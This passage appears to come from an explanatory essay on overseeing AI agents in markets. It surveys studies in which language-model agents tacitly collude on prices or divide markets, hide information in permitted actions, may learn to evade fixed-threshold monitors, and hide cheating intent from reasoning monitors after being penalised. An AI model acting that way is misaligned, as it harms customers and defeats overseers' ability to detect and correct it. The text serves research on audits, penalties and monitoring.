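Closing unapproved routes helps, but permitted actions can also carry information. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research on agents that hide information in ordinary messages, and notes that in markets the prices, quantities and timing of actions can act as signals. When one agent observes another's choice among *n* permitted options, that choice can carry up to log₂ *n* bits. The company can lower this limit by giving agents fewer choices, for example by using fixed templates for routine emails, but it can't lower it to zero without removing the decisions that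 make the agents useful.

Matching behaviour doesn't prove that a hidden channel exists. Two buying agents that run on the same model and read the same prices may choose the same supplier at the same moment without communicating. A monitor that treats every such match as evidence of secret messages would wrongly flag many agents that had only reasoned alike.

### High prices without an agreement

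Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, by learning that price cuts provoke retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion. The sellers need no secret channel, because they can get all the information they need from public prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would collude on prices. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They couldn't message each other, and their instructions told them to seek long-run profit but didn't mention collusion. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of the instructions, such as a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, affected how high the prices went. The researchers' analysis of the agents' behaviour and written plans suggested that the agents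 kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

Similar results have since appeared in other markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that chose how much of two products to make. The agents divided the market between them in all ten runs where each firm had lower costs for a different product, according to a summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could communicate, and that their tendency to collude varied between models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite Affonso (2026), in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. All these markets were simulated, so the results show that agents can reach such outcomes but not how often they do so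 in real trade.

The market that Lin and colleagues studied is simple enough to calculate. If the two firms together make *Q* units of a product, each unit sells for:

price = 100 − *Q*/2

Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. In the competitive outcome, called the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantities. The table compares this equilibrium with a complete division of the market, in which each firm makes only its cheaper product.

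| | Competition | Market division |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 46.7 units | 60 units |
| Each firm's output of its other product | 26.7 units | None |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit per firm per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

No single action in the right-hand column breaks a sensible rule. A firm may make 60 units of a product and may decide not to make another. The $70 price isn't suspicious by itself either, because it would be the competitive price if every cost were $10 higher. To distinguish the two situations, a gate would need data on the firms' costs and on how demand responds to price. Even then, whether a firm is colluding depends partly on what it would do if its rival changed course, which a single run doesn't show.

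In the case of the bank's information barrier that Kaptein and colleagues describe, somebody can name the forbidden combination in advance, and a gate with both agents' histories can look for it. But a gate that had every price and quantity from both firms would still need an estimate of how a competitive market would have behaved. Fatmi describes the same limit for Faramesh, which authorises each action separately and guarantees nothing about the joint result beyond what the policy and state already express.

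### Auditing a seller's record for regret

Although no single price gives collusion away, a long record may. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that a regulator test whether a seller has repeatedly passed up profit. For each price that the seller charged, the auditor asks how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on all those occasions, with rivals' prices as they were. The average missed profit is the seller's calibrated regret:

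regret = (1/*T*) Σₚ maxₚ′ Σₜ [πₜ(*p′*) − πₜ(*p*)]

Here *T* is the number of rounds, and πₜ(*p*) is the profit from price *p* in round *t*. The inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged *p*, and *p′* is the best replacement price for those rounds.

The same calculation works for quantities. When the two firms divide the market, firm 2 makes 60 units of product B and firm 1 makes none. If firm 1 made 20 units, the price of B would fall to $60 and firm 1 would earn $10 on each unit, so it passes up $200 every round. In the competitive outcome, firm 1 could not gain by changing its output, so its regret is zero.

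The audit needs no access to the seller's algorithm and no proof that the sellers communicated. It also catches a seller that keeps its price high because it fears retaliation, since the calculation holds the rivals' actions fixed. But a badly designed pricing program can also fail the audit by missing profitable prices, so failing doesn't prove collusion. Hartline and colleagues argue that a good program can collect enough data to pass.

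To calculate regret, the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. The original method requires sellers to try every price from time to time. In a 2025 sequel, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline and colleagues relax this requirement by calculating the highest regret that is consistent with the data. They also show that a weaker test, which compares the seller's results with the best single price for the whole period, isn't enough, because a rival can lead a seller that passes only this test into charging high prices.

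The auditor also needs a reliable figure for costs. If an auditor believed that product B cost firm 1 $70 a unit instead of $50, making it would appear unprofitable and the firm's calculated regret would fall to zero. The sequel describes this weakness and suggests limiting the audit to costs that are reasonable for the industry. An online marketplace could audit its sellers this way, but it could not test each new price, because regret becomes clear only over many rounds, after customers have already paid.

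### Penalties where the gate can't block

An organisation that can detect a violation only afterwards can still discourage it with a penalty. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. An agent that cares only about its expected profit has no reason to break the rule if:

*pF* ≥ *g*

In the market above, each firm gains about $356 a round from dividing the market. To deter this, the penalty must be at least $1,422 if an auditor detects it 25% of the time, or $356 if the auditor always detects it.

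False accusations weaken the deterrent, because a firm may pay the penalty even if it complies. If a compliant firm faces a penalty with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g*. With a false-accusation rate of 5%, the penalty needed in the example rises to $1,778. If the auditor is as likely to penalise a compliant firm as a violating one, no penalty can deter violations.

The gain and the chance of detection must also cover the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use an equivalent condition, but they compare the gain from one round with the chance of detection within a monitoring window. If the window lasts ten rounds, a firm can gain $3,556, and the penalty has to outweigh the whole amount.

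Monitors often lack the information to apply a rule exactly. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to adapt the rule to the monitor instead of improving the monitor. Suppose a rule requires approval before payment, but the records give only the date of each event. If the payment is dated Monday and the approval Tuesday, the buyer has broken the rule. If both are dated Monday, the records don't show which came first. An adapted rule could forbid only payments dated before their approval. It would never penalise a compliant buyer, but it would miss violations where the payment and approval have the same date.

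The method constructs an adapted rule that the monitor can always judge correctly, and no other such rule detects more violations of the original. The adapted rule penalises an agent only if every possible explanation would make its action forbidden, whereas a cautious gate refuses an action if any possible explanation would. The missed violations lower *p*, so the penalty must be higher.

Penalties also don't undo the harm, so a fine after the $5,000 deposit won't recover the money. An AI agent owns nothing, so a fine affects it only if its objective counts the loss, or if its owner pays and then changes the agent.

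### An experiment with fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in a market based on the one by Lin and colleagues. Two language-model agents each ran a firm and chose how much of two products to make each round. Each agent received its costs, up to 30 rounds of market history and its own earlier notes, and was told to maximise long-run profit. It could make at most 100 units a round and could not contact its rival directly.

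The researchers used six pairings. Three put two copies of the same model against each other (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three combined different models. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime:

- **Ungoverned:** the agents received no rules on competition.
- **Constitutional:** a notice in each prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned of possible monitoring, but violations had no consequences.
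- **Institutional:** software looked for signs of collusion, penalised firms and sent each agent a notice every round.

The software in the institutional regime uses fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks for firms that change their output in the same direction at once, output levels that stay unusually similar, high market concentration, and firms that specialise in one product. A first detection leads to a warning. If the signs persist, the software fines the firm 35% of its profit for the round, which can rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it can suspend a firm, for example for five rounds. Firms that improve can earn credits that reduce their fines.

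A public file, which the researchers call a governance graph, lists all the statuses a firm can have and all the permitted changes between them. The software may take only the steps in this file, and it logs each one. Apart from suspensions, it never changes the quantities a firm has chosen.

The researchers measured collusion in two ways. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds the squares of the firms' market shares for a product, so with two firms it ranges from 0.5 for equal shares to 1 for a monopoly. The coefficient of variation (CV) divides the standard deviation of a firm's output across products by its average, so it's higher for more specialised firms. For each measure, the researchers calculated the excess over the competitive outcome:

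excess = (observed value − competitive value) / competitive value

They then combined the two into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the worked example, complete division raises the HHI from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86. Any excess above 0.80 is enough for tier 4.

| Measure | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
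| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average HHI excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Average CV excess of the more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institutional regime had a lower average tier than both alternatives in all six pairings. The test for these differences gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings. Combining different models made little difference, so a marketplace can't count on a variety of agents to prevent collusion. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and for two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the prohibition.

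The institution didn't eliminate the pattern, since no run reached tier 0. It also had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times.

The tiers measure how firms divide production, not how much customers pay. Lin and colleagues found that agents often settled on an allocation of roughly 80 to 5. If these figures are units, the firms together supply 85 units of each product at a price of $57.50, which is below the competitive price of $63.33. A lower tier therefore doesn't prove that customers paid less. Average total profit fell by 16%, but this may reflect the fines as well as stronger competition. The software checks for the same concentration and specialisation that determine the tier, so firms may have learned to avoid that pattern without competing harder in other ways. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit such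 fixed thresholds.

### Incentives or notices?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the improvement to incentives, and the fines were large enough to make this plausible. In the worked example, a fine of 35% of the $1,800 profit is $630, so the expected fine exceeds the $356 gain if the chance of being fined is above about 56%. That threshold falls to about 26% when the fine is 75% of profit, and to about 20% when it is 100%. Since most runs involved some enforcement, a firm that only wanted profit could have had reason to diversify.

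But the notices also advised firms under review to "Diversify across commodities" and to avoid lasting specialisation, both of which lower a firm's tier. They gave the firm's status, its rival's status, and how many more rounds of good conduct would bring relief. An agent could have improved its score just by following these instructions, without weighing a fine against a profit.

The constitutional regime rules out only the simplest version of this explanation. Its general prohibition didn't work, but its notice was the same in every round and included no advice on how to recover from a penalty. The institutional regime added fines, personal feedback and specific advice at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

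Two more conditions would help separate these causes. In one, agents would receive the same notices but pay no fines. In the other, they would pay the fines but be told only the amount, with no advice. The researchers varied the prominence of fines and the timing of credits when they tuned the system, but in their main results they compared only the three complete regimes.

One of the published notices suggests that neither mechanism always worked. By round 25, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028.20 in penalties and faced a penalty rate of 100% of its profits, yet it had no recent rounds of good conduct.

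The cause affects whether the design can be reused elsewhere. If agents respond to fines, the approach should carry over to markets where nobody knows in advance what good behaviour looks like. If they mainly follow advice, the system is a more effective prompt, and other text in the agent's context could override it. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that, in this market, rules with monitoring, feedback and consequences reduced specialisation far more than a written ban did.

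### What evidence from inside a model adds

None of these remedies shows why an agent acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this text can find evidence missing from the action itself. In the deposit example, the buyer might have written that the supplier was closing but that the order was due on Friday. In a market, an agent's notes might show that it was keeping its price high to avoid a price war, although that wouldn't prove an agreement.

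In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that checked only its actions. But when they penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. This is a serious drawback for any system of fines based on reasoning text, because the penalty can remove the evidence it depends on.

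Reasoning can be misleading even without such pressure. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Innocent reasoning is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe, though incriminating reasoning is still a good reason to pause the action.

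A model's internal representations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, are another source of evidence. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise patterns in these numbers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a probe for deception on Llama 3.3 70B. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still did not consider its performance good enough for a robust defence. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model normally doesn't have.

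The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 also show that the value of written reasoning differs between models. Error rates measured on one model may therefore be too low for its successor.

A gate that uses such evidence relies on a judge, which can miss violations and block legitimate actions. The purchasing company could hold a payment for review when the reasoning looks suspicious, but reassuring reasoning shouldn't override another rule that would stop the payment. Whenever its provider changes the model, the company should repeat its tests with planted cases, such as a deposit to a test supplier that the buyer has just learned is closing. Even if the monitor no longer catches these cases, the credit check before each deposit still works because it doesn't depend on what the buyer writes.
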